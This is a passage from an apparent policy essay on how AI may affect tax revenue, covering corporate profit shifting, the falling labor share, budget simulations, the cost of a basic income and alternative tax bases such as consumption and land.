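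The FACT Coalition, a campaign group, estimates that Microsoft saved almost $3.5 billion through Ireland that year, while ITEP puts the saving at $4.3 billion. ITEP's figure equals the difference between the American rate of 21 percent and Ireland's ordinary rate of 12.5 percent, applied to all $50.5 billion. None of these figures separates AI from Windows, Office and Microsoft's other products, so they show where an AI company can put its profits but not how much profit its AI models have earned.

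Other companies seem to keep more of their technology at home. Google and Facebook moved important technology rights back to the United States around 2020, after Ireland closed the Double Irish and Congress created a new deduction. Companies can deduct part of their income from foreign customers if they hold their rights in America. In 2025 this saved Alphabet $3.9 billion and Nvidia, the chipmaker, about $3.3 billion, according to figures in ITEP's *Bigger Corporations, Bigger Tax Breaks*. The deduction reduced the tax rate on such income to about 13 percent that year, close to Ireland's rate, which is partly why the profits stayed in the United States.

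OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet faced the same choices about where to put large profits. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). If tax law treats the whole $21 billion difference as a loss, OpenAI can use it to reduce its later federal taxes by up to $4.4 billion. A company with such losses could earn profits for years before it needed a tax haven to lower its taxes.

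OpenAI's EU headquarters is in Ireland, where it had more than 120 employees in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*. But an office that sells to European customers need not own the models it sells. Similarly, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company is a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco, but that does not show which subsidiary owns the rights to its models. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) explains that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and an accounting loss of about $80 billion, caused by revaluing notes it had issued, but neither figure is its taxable profit.

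For the companies that do make large profits, tax breaks for investment currently save more tax than foreign affiliates do. ITEP found that Microsoft saved $11.9 billion in 2025 by deducting the cost of equipment faster than it wears out, about three times what it saved through Ireland. Meta saved at least $12.6 billion by deducting research costs immediately. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, names AI spending as a big reason corporate tax payments are falling while profits rise sharply.

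Across 706 profitable American companies, federal tax came to 10.4 percent of US profits in 2025, less than half the 21 percent rate, according to ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*. Faster deductions mostly postpone tax, whereas booking profits in Ireland lowers it permanently. A company that deducts all of a data center's cost this year has nothing left to deduct for it next year, so its tax bill should rise again if investment slows.

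New accounting disclosures show that large American companies often pay more tax abroad than at home, and the FACT Coalition's *New Disclosures Reveal Continued Use of Tax Havens by Major American Corporations* (2026) emphasizes this pattern. Profit shifting can cause it, but so can a year of heavy investment in American data centers, which makes comparisons of tax paid in different countries harder to interpret.

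### What AI changes for large groups

Large groups are limited more by what the rules allow than by advisers' fees, which do not deter a group that can save billions of dollars a year. Microsoft, for example, shifted profits to Ireland without the help of a language model. The minimum tax tightens the limit set by the rules. It is based on the tax a group ends up paying in a country, so the group gains no more from a new way to reach a 5 percent rate than from an old one.

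AI could still help a group look for gaps in the definitions. For example, the minimum tax averages a group's profits within each country. If an affiliate earns a profit of 50 taxed at 5 percent, the group can move another 50 taxed at 25 percent into the same country. The average rate is then 15 percent, the minimum, so no top-up tax is due. Dozens of countries have written the minimum tax into their own laws, with exemptions that keep changing, and a program that compares all these laws might find better combinations.

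At first, AI will probably save large multinationals more on paperwork than on tax. They have just completed the first filing season for the minimum tax, and the software company Orbitax reviewed filings in 34 jurisdictions (Bramwell, 2026). Using AI to prepare these filings would reduce the work involved but not the tax owed.

Tax authorities could use AI to read the thousands of documents in a case like Facebook's and to test how much each assumption affects the price. This would help them choose better inputs than the IRS did. But the company could use AI to produce as many plausible forecasts as it liked, and a judge would still have to choose one.

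Authorities may also lack the motivation to bring such cases. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2018), in an earlier version of their paper, argue that officials in high-tax countries mostly pursue profits that companies have booked in other high-tax countries. Those cases are easier to win and often end in an agreement between the two governments, but they only move revenue from one to the other. If AI made every case cheaper, officials might take on more of the hard cases or just more of the easy ones.

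AI may affect profit shifting more by changing how companies work than by making tax advice cheaper. Under current international guidelines, an affiliate that merely owns intellectual property should not keep all the profit from it. Affiliates whose staff control its development must get a share, which limits how much profit a group can book in a country where it has few qualified staff. If AI agents write most of the software, however, a group might need to move only a dozen senior managers to a low-tax country, rather than hundreds of engineers, to claim that it controls development there. Nobody has tested this argument in court, but if it succeeded, groups could more easily choose where to book their profit.

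Automation also turns wages into payments that multinational groups can shift between countries. When a German insurer replaces call center workers with an AI service, it stops paying salaries that Germany taxes and starts paying fees, perhaps to an Irish affiliate of an American company. Germany can tax whatever the insurer saves, but the AI company may report most of its profit elsewhere.

### Firms below the threshold

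Cheaper advice matters more to groups with revenue below €750 million, because the minimum tax does not apply to them. In the royalty example, a small group would owe 9 and a large one 17. A small group therefore saves twice as much tax with the same structure, if it can afford to set it up.

Suppose the structure costs €1 million a year, with €600,000 for advice and documents and €400,000 for staff, directors and an office abroad. It saves 16 percent of profit, so a group needs a profit of at least €6.25 million to break even. If AI cuts the cost of advice and documents to €50,000, the break-even point falls to about €2.8 million. Even if they were free, it would fall only to €2.5 million, because the group would still have to pay for the staff, directors and office.

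Many countries also tax a parent company on royalties that its foreign subsidiaries earn in low-tax countries, which can cancel the saving from shifting profit there. Moving valuable rights abroad can trigger an immediate tax bill. AI can explain these rules and sometimes find a way around them, but a family firm with all its programmers in Stuttgart would have a weak case for booking most of its profit in another country. A tax authority that can spend nine years in court with Facebook will not do the same over €1 million, so the firm might expect nobody to check and try anyway.

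Profit shifting by groups below the €750 million threshold could add only a limited amount to the total. When the OECD first used this threshold, for a reporting rule in 2015, it estimated that the groups above it had about 90 percent of multinationals' revenue. If profits are divided in the same way and smaller groups began to shift as large a share of theirs as the big ones do, total shifting would grow by about a ninth. This estimate leaves out firms that have no foreign affiliates today but would create one if AI made it easy.

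Governments set the threshold high partly to spare smaller firms the work of calculating their tax rate in every country. If AI greatly reduces that work, governments could lower the threshold at less cost to business. Smaller groups would then have much less reason to copy Microsoft.

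## What happens to revenue when wages shrink

Even a country that stopped all profit shifting could lose revenue to automation, because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. The loss depends on the difference between the two tax rates and on how far labor's share of income falls. Economic growth can offset some or all of the loss.

### How much revenue comes from wages

In the average OECD country, personal income tax brought in 23.7 percent of tax revenue in 2023, according to OECD (2025). Most of it comes from employees' pay, which supplied at least 60 percent in 24 of the 29 countries that broke the tax down by type of income. Ten of the 29 got less than 5 percent from capital income such as dividends and rents. In the Netherlands the contribution from capital was negative, because deductions for mortgage interest outweighed the tax.

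Social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, bring in roughly another quarter of revenue. Taxes on wages therefore supply about 40 percent of the total in a typical OECD country. Corporate income tax averages 11.8 percent of revenue, according to the Tax Foundation.

The US federal government depends much more on labor. Roughly three quarters of its revenue comes from labor, partly because it has no value-added tax. Britain is closer to the OECD average. Its income tax and National Insurance raise about 18.5 percent of GDP, out of total receipts of about 41 percent, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official budget watchdog. These figures imply a share of 45 percent, although this includes income tax on pensions and dividends.

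### Tax rates on wages and profits

Across the OECD, income tax and social security contributions averaged 35.1 percent of the cost of employing a single worker on the average wage in 2025. *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that this was the highest figure since 2016.

The OBR puts the effective tax rate in Britain at 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits. The 46 percent looks too high for wages alone. Wages and salaries are 40 percent of British GDP, so a 46 percent rate implies revenue of about 18.5 percent of GDP. The OBR seems to have reached that figure by counting all income tax as if it fell on wages, including the tax that pensioners and landlords pay. The real difference between the two rates is probably smaller than 19 points.

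For the United States, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, built up a rate on the capital income that AI might generate:

1. New investments that earn just enough to be worthwhile pay about 10 percent, mainly because companies can deduct equipment so quickly.
2. Larger profits, and profits from existing assets, pay 21 percent in corporate tax. Shareholders then pay about 9 percent on what is left, which makes 28 percent in all.
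3. If half of the income is of each kind, the average is 19 percent.
4. A rough allowance for evasion brings it down to 15 percent.

They compare this with 25.9 percent, the average federal tax rate for the fifth of households with the highest incomes. This may understate the difference between tax rates on labor and capital, because the top fifth's income includes a good deal of capital income. Step 4 is a guess, but it is one of the few places where a budget simulation quantifies leakage.

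### A smaller share of a larger economy

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. The government takes 30 percent of labor income and 15 percent of capital income, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. If the workers' share falls to 40 percent and output stays the same, it collects 12 + 9 = 21. Output would have to grow by about 14 percent to bring revenue back to 24.

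More generally, revenue as a share of output is

k + s(w − k)

where s is the labor share, w is the tax rate on labor and k is the rate on capital. If the two rates were equal, the labor share would make no difference to revenue. With the 15-point difference in the example, a 20-point fall in the labor share costs 3 percent of output. With Dynan and colleagues' rates it would cost about 2 percent, and with the OBR's nearly 4 percent.

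A fall in labor's share need not mean a fall in what workers earn. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that if AI makes output boom, the level of labor income may hold up even as the capital share rises. In the example, wages stay at 60 if output grows by half:

| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
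| Labor share falls to 40%, no growth | 100 | 40 | 60 | 21 |
| Labor share falls, output grows 14% | 114.3 | 45.7 | 68.6 | 24 |
| Labor share falls, output grows 50% | 150 | 60 | 90 | 31.5 |

In the last row, the government collects almost a third more than before, and it is possible that no worker has lost anything. In the third row, revenue is unchanged, but workers as a group earn a quarter less, so they may need more government help. If the government's costs grow with the economy because it has to pay nurses and teachers competitive salaries, revenue of 24 would also buy less in an economy of 114 than it did in an economy of 100.

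Leakage reduces revenue more as the labor share falls. Dynan and colleagues take 4 points off the capital rate to allow for evasion. If cheaper tax planning took off another 4, cutting the rate in the example from 15 to 11 percent, the government would lose 1.6 before automation and 2.4 after it. Revenue would then be 18.6, and output would have to grow by 29 percent to restore it to 24. Premises 1 and 2 therefore worsen the problem in premise 3, but in this example the shift from wages to profits reduces revenue more than the extra leakage does.

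### The labor share so far

The American labor share fell to 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Popular Information reports that it was 63.9 percent in early 2000.

Pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits took a record share.

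AI cannot explain most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. In a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Barr said the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes. AI may have contributed to the drop of nearly one percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026, but one quarter of data is too little to separate its effect from everything else that affects profits.

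In the year to the third quarter, hourly pay grew by 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour grew by 2.4 percent. Workers' share of output therefore shrank even though their pay rose, as in Weinzierl's benign case. Hours worked did not change during the quarter, so there was no sign of mass job loss. The Tax Foundation accepts that hiring for entry-level office jobs has slowed but sees only weak evidence that AI is the main cause.

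Tax receipts so far do not show a shrinking payroll base, although the international figures are old. OECD (2025) reports that between 2023 and 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 OECD countries, and income tax revenue rose in 28. Governments had raised effective tax rates on labor to pay for growing spending, which leaves them more exposed if premise 3 is right.

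Britain's labor share has stayed at about 55 percent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as computers and the internet spread. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects AI to replace the work of some people, make others more productive and create new tasks, but it does not claim to know which effect will be largest. It estimates that AI could replace about 10 percent of British workers over the next decade and complement the work of another 30 percent.

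### What budget simulations find

The OBR nevertheless estimated how a large fall in wages as a share of GDP would affect tax revenue. In its scenario, wages and salaries drop from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 20 percent in 2075–76, which is near the extreme of what economists have modeled. GDP is the same as in its main projection. Tax revenue falls from 38 percent of GDP to just under 35.

The scenario is milder than it sounds because the economy would also grow. The OBR expects growth of about 1.5 percent a year after inflation, which would nearly double the economy in those 45 years. Wages would make up half as large a share of it, so total wages would end up roughly where they began, and tax revenue would be about three quarters higher in real terms. But the OBR also expects spending, before interest, to rise from 40 to 49 percent of GDP, mostly because of health care and pensions.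 The gap between spending and revenue would widen by 9 points even without automation, and automation would add almost 4 more.

Dynan and colleagues ran several scenarios for the US federal budget over 30 years. Without extra growth from AI, they expect federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent. The last column shows how much lower debt would be than that:

| What AI does | Extra output after 30 years | Reduction in debt, in points of GDP |
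|---|---|---|
| Raises all incomes in proportion | 16% | 39 |
| Raises only the top fifth's incomes | 16% | 49 |
| Same, with 2% fewer people in work | 16% | 49 |
| Raises only the top fifth's capital income, with 6% fewer people in work | 35% | 49 |
| Same growth, but the top fifth gains from wages too | 35% | 94 |

Debt falls in every row, even when owners of capital take all the gains. The last two rows show that the shift to capital removes almost half of the improvement that the same growth would otherwise bring. The second row shows that if AI widens income differences, the income tax collects more, because its rates rise with income.

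These results assume that capital receives only the additional income from AI, so people who keep their jobs earn as much as they would have without it. Dynan and colleagues also did not estimate the effect of displaced workers' lost income. Of the 39-point improvement in the first row, 30 points come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from revenue growing faster. If Congress let pensions and public services keep up with everyone else's income, as it has tended to do with many programs, much of the gain would disappear.

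Iselin and Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab looked at a shorter period, and TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) summarizes their results. Rapid growth from AI could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3 percent. The increase would be about twice as large if the labor and capital shares stayed at their 2026 levels, so the shift to capital again removes about half of the gain without turning it into a loss. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) cautions against relying on such estimates, because nobody knows how far the labor share will fall and Congress might respond by taxing capital more heavily.

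The most pessimistic simulation comes from the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, models six scenarios for an average OECD country. Over ten years, total tax revenue ranged from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. With modest support for displaced workers, the worst case was a 28 percent decline.

Part of the difference is that the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies, whereas Ieong and colleagues consider a country where much of the profit goes to foreign companies. They go too far in saying that such a country entirely loses its right to tax that income, since it can still tax what its own firms save by using AI and any profit that a foreign company books there. But they also count the revenue lost if competition forces firms to pass their savings on as lower prices or free services, which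 benefits customers but leaves no profit to tax.

### The case that the tax base will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that these worries are overstated. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, ITIF calculates that the labor share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent within a year for the federal government to collect less money than it does now. Because the economy keeps growing, the share would have to keep falling for revenue to stay below today's level, to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth. ITIF calls this close to implausible, since the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percentage points a year over 73 years.

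ITIF's arithmetic is sound, but its test is too easy to pass. It compares revenue in dollars, without adjusting for inflation. By the tenth year, GDP in its model is more than 50 percent larger, partly because prices have risen. If the government still collected the original $4.7 trillion, its revenue would have fallen from about 17 percent of GDP to 11 percent, but ITIF would not count this as erosion. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, revenue would buy less than at the start once the labor share fell to about 36 percent, well before it reached 21 percent.

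In another respect, ITIF understates its own case, because its model subtracts the tax on lost wages but adds nothing for the tax on the profits that replace them. If those profits were taxed at 15 percent, against the 17 percent that ITIF assumes for wages, even a labor share of 21 percent would reduce revenue by only 0.7 percent of GDP.

A better test is whether revenue grows as fast as the economy. At Dynan and colleagues' tax rates, a 10-point fall in the labor share would reduce revenue by about 1.1 percent of GDP, or around 6 percent of federal revenue. That would be a serious budget problem, but most of the tax base would remain. The BLS measure of the U.S. labor share has already fallen 11 points since 2000, about four times as fast as ITIF's long-run average, yet Dynan and colleagues find no trend in federal revenue as a share of GDP over the past six decades. Growing inequality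 among workers may have supported revenue by pushing more income into higher tax brackets.

ITIF also argues that displaced workers will find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of technology. Revenue depends on the pay in those jobs as well as their number. Suppose an employer spends €50,000 a year on a worker, of which the government takes 35 percent, or €17,500. The employer replaces her with an AI service that costs €20,000 a year, then pays 25 percent tax on the €30,000 it saves, or €7,500. If the AI company pays no tax in the country, the government is €10,000 a year worse off.

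The result changes if she finds other work. If her new job costs her employer €30,000 and is taxed at 30 percent, it would bring in €9,000 in tax, and the government would lose only €1,000. If she earned her old pay, the government would gain €7,500.

When American telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, many of the operators were, a decade later, in lower-paid occupations or no longer working, according to research that Dynan and colleagues cite. But younger people entering the workforce found other jobs, so total employment recovered even though many of the operators remained worse off.

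### Gains that are never taxed

Another reason for optimism is that governments already tax profits and property. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025 partly because data centers paid so much property tax. The article adds that investors who sell shares in AI companies could owe capital gains tax. But owners of valuable shares often do not sell them.

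Suppose a founder's shares cost her $1 million and rise to $101 million. She owes nothing on the $100 million gain while she keeps them. She can borrow against the shares for money to spend, and the loan does not count as income. When she dies, American law treats her heirs as if they had bought the shares for $101 million, a rule called stepped-up basis. They can sell the next day without owing income tax, so nobody ever pays it on the $100 million gain. The estate may owe estate tax, a separate tax with its own exemptions and planning industry.

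An owner who eventually sells shares still benefits from waiting. If $100 of shares grows by 7 percent a year for 30 years, it becomes $761. A 20 percent tax on the gain at the end leaves $629, while taxing the gain every year at the same rate would leave only $513. Waiting has the same effect as cutting the yearly tax rate from 20 percent to about 10, and holding the shares until death cuts it to zero. This is why Dynan and colleagues use an effective rate of 9 percent on capital gains, about a third of the 25.9 percent that the top fifth pays overall.

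The company itself still owes corporate tax on its profits. But share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, so an AI company's owners can become very rich years before it has much profit to tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest in an article for Brookings that, in a more distant scenario, AI systems might run companies themselves and reinvest most of the surplus, which would leave little taxable profit.

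A founder can avoid tax without AI by keeping her shares and borrowing against them, and wealthy families have long had advisers who arrange the loans. AI could make the same plan practical for people with a few million dollars. Better enforcement cannot stop the largest fortunes from avoiding tax this way, because the law itself allows it.

### Spending when people lose work

Premise 4 is that demand for transfers rises while revenue is under pressure. In a recession, some of this rise in demand is automatic. Laid-off American workers can generally claim unemployment insurance worth about half their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. As incomes fall, more people also become eligible for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes.

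The increases can be large. According to federal budget records, unemployment benefits rose from about $35 billion in fiscal 2007 to about $160 billion in 2010, after the financial crisis. The number of people on food stamps grew from about 26 million in 2007 to nearly 48 million in 2013. In fiscal 2020, during the pandemic, unemployment benefits cost more than $450 billion, largely because Congress extended them to people who did not normally qualify and added a weekly supplement.

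After a recession, most people eventually return to work and spending on these programs falls again. But if AI removed an occupation for good, its workers might need more than six months to retrain, and their unemployment insurance would run out before they finished. Under current law, spending on the benefit would therefore rise less than the need for it. The United States also offers these workers little other help. It spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to GDP, as the average advanced economy, and its program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade has stopped accepting new participants.

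So whether premise 4 leads to higher *spending* depends heavily on what legislators decide. In Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario, 6 percent fewer people work, which is about 10 million people in today's labor force. If Congress replaced half of a $60,000 annual wage for each of them, it would cost about $300 billion a year. That is more than the largest revenue gain the Yale Budget Lab expects from AI in 2030, although job losses on this scale would probably come much later.

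An earlier Yale study, from May 2026, estimated that if productivity grew 2.5 percent a year without mass unemployment, the national debt would level off relative to the economy. If many people lost their jobs and the government helped those who could not find work, AI would still improve the budget, but by less, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). According to Fortune's account of the same study (2026), AI would completely reverse the rise in the debt only if the government did not support the workers AI displaced.

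Cheaper public services could help offset the lost revenue. The OBR projects that British health spending will rise from 8 percent of GDP to 13 percent by 2075–76, but only to about 9 percent if health costs stop growing faster than the economy, for example because technology makes hospitals more productive. A saving of 4 percent of GDP would be as large as the revenue lost in its low-wage scenario. But health costs have outpaced the economy largely because productivity has grown more slowly in hospitals than elsewhere. If AI raises productivity faster in offices than in hospitals, that gap will widen and health care will take up more of the budget.

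## Paying for transfers when income is easier to shelter

According to this argument, revenue will fall short when people most need help. The size of any shortfall depends on how much capital income escapes tax, how much the help costs and which other taxes the government can use.

### What leakage costs

In the earlier example of an economy with output of 100, revenue fell from 24 to 21 when capital's share of income rose from 40 to 60 percent. If cheaper tax planning then lets owners shelter a fifth of their capital income, on top of whatever already escaped tax, only 48 of the 60 remains taxable at 15 percent, and revenue falls to 19.2.

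| | No new leakage | A fifth of capital income escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 21 | 19.2 |
| Growth needed to bring revenue back to 24 | 14% | 25% |
| Extra tax on capital to fund a transfer of 10% of output | 16.7 points | 20.8 points |
| Extra tax on capital to fund the transfer and restore revenue to 24 | 21.7 points | 30.8 points |

In the last row, the tax rate on capital rises from 15 percent to about 37 percent without the new leakage and about 46 percent with it. Leakage loses more revenue as the rate rises. The 12 of income that escapes tax would have brought in 1.8 at 15 percent, but 5.5 at 46 percent.

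Leakage of a fifth is a pessimistic guess. British companies fail to pay about 18 percent of the corporation tax they owe, so AI would have to add more leakage than all the error, carelessness and evasion that HMRC now counts in that tax. Paying for the transfer accounts for most of the increase in the tax rate. It takes 16.7 percentage points even if nobody shelters anything new, and the leakage adds about 4.

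### How high the rate can go

The table assumes that owners would report as much income at a 46 percent tax rate as at 15 percent. In practice, they would work harder to avoid the higher rate, and some would save or invest less.

Economists measure this response with e, the percentage by which reported income falls when the share people keep after tax falls by 1 percent. If a tax rate rises from 20 to 28 percent, people keep 72 cents of each dollar instead of 80, which is 10 percent less. If e is 0.5, they report about 5 percent less income.

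A higher rate brings in more tax on the income people still report, but loses the tax on the income that disappears. The two effects cancel out at a rate of

1 ÷ (1 + e)

Beyond that point, raising the rate reduces revenue. In the example, the government collects 9 from capital at a rate of 15 percent, and needs 19 if capital is to pay for the transfer too. This is what it could do without the sudden leakage in the first table:

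| e | Rate that raises the most | Most the tax on capital can raise | Rate needed to raise 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 33.4 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25.0 | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 17.6 | None is high enough |

The formula gives a ceiling rather than a target, because a government should also consider the harm a tax does to the people who pay it. It understates the revenue a government can raise when income that escapes one tax is taxed under another, as when an owner takes a salary instead of dividends.

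The elasticity e depends partly on how much people want to work and save, which governments can hardly change, and partly on how easily people can hide, relabel or postpone income. Governments control much of the second part through the deductions they offer and how strictly they check returns, so e is partly a policy choice. Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, found evidence in American tax returns that people's response to tax rates depended on which deductions they could claim. This helps explain why earlier estimates differed so much.

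Kopczuk estimated that the 1986 US tax reform, which lowered rates and removed deductions, cut the economic cost of collecting an extra dollar by 2 cents. About half of that came from removing deductions. This is a small gain for one of the largest tax reforms in US history, so a single law is unlikely to lower e very far.

Premises 1 and 2 are both claims about e, which rises when tax planning gets cheaper and falls when enforcement improves. If AI raised e from 0.5 to 1, the government in the example could no longer pay for a transfer that a 37 percent tax would have covered at the lower value.

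Closing a shelter also raises more revenue when the tax rate is higher. If the government stops owners from sheltering 10 units of income, it gains 1.5 units at a 15 percent rate and 3.7 at 37 percent. A country that plans to redistribute a lot therefore has more reason to pay for auditors and remove deductions, and it would do well to start before it raises the rate.

### What a basic income would cost

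A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whatever they earn. A critic quoted by Semafor says that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget.

That figure implies about 308 million recipients. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projected federal revenue of $5.6 trillion and spending of $7.4 trillion for fiscal 2026, and it puts the population at 349 million. Paying everyone would cost about $4.2 trillion, or three quarters of federal revenue and 13 percent of GDP. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports the deficit that year before any such payments, and borrowing for them would triple it. The example's transfer of 10 percent of output would come to about $760 a month per person.

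The gross cost of $4.2 trillion overstates how much money would move from some people to others, because most people would pay for part or all of their own basic income. Suppose the government takes half of each dollar of other income until it has recovered the whole $12,000. Someone with no other income keeps the full payment. Someone who earns $10,000 gives back $5,000 and keeps $7,000. Anyone who earns $24,000 or more gives it all back and adds nothing to the net cost, which is therefore a fraction of the gross cost. However, people with low pay would lose half of any extra earnings on top of their existing taxes.

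The government could also replace some existing benefits. But it could not save much on pensions this way without making retired people poorer, because $12,000 is well below the average Social Security pension.

The net cost depends on how many people have other income, and automation could reduce that number. If 10 million people lost jobs that paid over $24,000 and had no other income, the net cost would rise by $120 billion a year even though the government's payments stayed the same. If hardly anyone earned wages, the net cost would approach the full $4.2 trillion, and owners of capital would have to cover nearly all of it. An estimate based on today's incomes is therefore too low for the future of widespread job loss that leads many people to want a basic income.

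### Which taxes suit which stage

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examine which taxes would suit an economy where machines do a growing share of the work. They divide the change into two stages. In stage 1, people earn less from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In stage 2, AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it, for example in new data centers and power plants.

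Wage taxes raise less and less during stage 1. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a wage tax can raise. If people work 0.5 percent less whenever the share of pay they keep falls by 1 percent, that maximum is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, 33 percent when it is 40 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent. Even 33 percent of output is nearly twice what the US federal government now collects from all its taxes, but raising that much would require a wage tax of 83 percent.

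One proposal would move the main tax burden to consumption. A 25 percent tax on all purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages combined with a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, since either way $100 of wages or existing wealth buys $80 worth of goods. People who save and spend later pay the same rate as people who spend now, so the tax does not discourage saving.

A consumption tax also doesn't depend on most of what tax planners do. A shopper pays the same tax on a purchase whether she calls her income a bonus or a capital gain, and wherever her company booked its profit. A founder who borrows against her shares owes no income tax on the loan, but she pays consumption tax when she buys a yacht with it.

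Today the main limit on taxation is that people work less when taxes are too high. As work becomes less important, Korinek and Lockwood expect other limits, including evasion and the cost of administration, to become the main constraints. If they are right, the contest between tax planners and tax authorities will matter more after automation. Korinek and Lockwood see a supporting role for taxes on ordinary returns to capital where such limits keep the consumption tax low.

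In stage 2, even a consumption tax misses most of the economy, because companies that reinvest nearly everything sell little to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best tax takes a yearly share equal to the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. If the capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to keep growing. If people are less willing to put off consumption, the best share at the same 20 percent growth rate is about 11 percent.

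Stage 2 is hypothetical, and the model assumes that the government can find and measure all of this capital. A company with good advisers would presumably dispute how much capital it had, as Facebook disputed the value of its technology.

### Comparing the options

Americans misreport 1 percent of their wages, but 55 percent of the income that nobody else reports to the IRS. So it matters a great deal who tells the government about a tax base. The amounts in the last column are rough and apply to the United States, except where the table names California:

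| Source of money | Who reports the base | Main way to avoid it | How easily it moves | What it could raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Sellers, and businesses that buy from them | Unrecorded sales, private spending through a company | Not easily, except for online and luxury purchases | $210 billion a year per percentage point, if it covers everything |
| Land | Public registries and assessors | Low valuations | Not at all | Limited, but more if rents rise |
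| Computing power | Data center operators | Building or renting abroad | Easily before construction, hardly at all afterward | Depends on how much stays in the country |
| AI services for consumers | AI companies | Foreign sellers, claims of business use | Easily | A few billion dollars a year at 2025 sales |
| Wealth | Owners and appraisers | Low valuations, moving away | Easily between states | $30 billion to $100 billion, once, in California |
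| Shares owned by the public | Companies, to all shareholders | Keeping profits or paying insiders in other ways | Not a problem, because the shares cover the whole company | $50 billion a year per $1 trillion of shares, at a 5% return |

### Consumption

Consumption is about two thirds of American output by Korinek and Lockwood's figures, so a tax of about 20 percent on all of it would pay for the $12,000 basic income. Consumption taxes usually exempt some spending, such as rent and medical care, so the actual rate would have to be higher. If sellers passed the whole tax on to buyers, the $12,000 would buy only as much as $10,000 did before.

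A basic income would reverse the tendency of consumption taxes to fall hardest on the poor, which is a common objection to them. With a 20% tax and a $12,000 basic income, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods would pay $4,000 in tax and come out $8,000 ahead, while someone who buys $60,000 worth would break even.

Most rich countries use a value-added tax, which gives businesses a reason to report one another's sales. Suppose the rate is 20 percent and a mill sells flour to a baker for €100 plus €20 in tax. The baker makes bread from the flour and sells it for €300 plus €60 in tax. She sends the government €40, the €60 she collected minus the €20 she paid. She can subtract the €20 only if she has an invoice from the mill, so her claim gives officials a record of the mill's sale.

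Electronic invoicing sends the tax authority a copy of each invoice around the time of sale, and software can immediately check whether the seller's records match the buyer's. When Peru introduced it in phases, economists at the International Monetary Fund found that firms reported over 5 percent more sales and purchases in the first year. The effect was concentrated among small firms, which is encouraging because they account for much of the unpaid tax. But higher reported sales raise less tax when firms also report more purchases to deduct.

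Electronic invoices help less with sales to consumers, who have no tax to reclaim and so no reason to want an invoice. They also cannot show whether a purchase was for business. An owner who buys a car through her company can reclaim the tax and then use the car to drive her children to school. AI could help her write a convincing business reason for the purchase, as it could help a company describe doubtful research.

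A more basic problem is that very rich people spend little of what they gain. If a founder's shares rise by $100 million and she spends $2 million, a 20 percent consumption tax takes $400,000, or 0.4 percent of her gain, while a nurse who spends all her pay is taxed on all of it. The founder or her heirs will pay more if they ever spend the rest, but the government needs money for transfers now. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a version that taxes income minus savings at rising rates. Officials would have to measure income and savings again, which would bring back many opportunities for tax planning.

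### Land and other rents

Economists define a rent as a return above the minimum needed to get someone to supply something. Bare land is the classic example, because it would exist whatever its owner earned from it. A tax on land does not reduce the amount of land, and the owner cannot move it to a tax haven. If the tax excludes the value of buildings, building more on the land does not raise the owner's tax bill.

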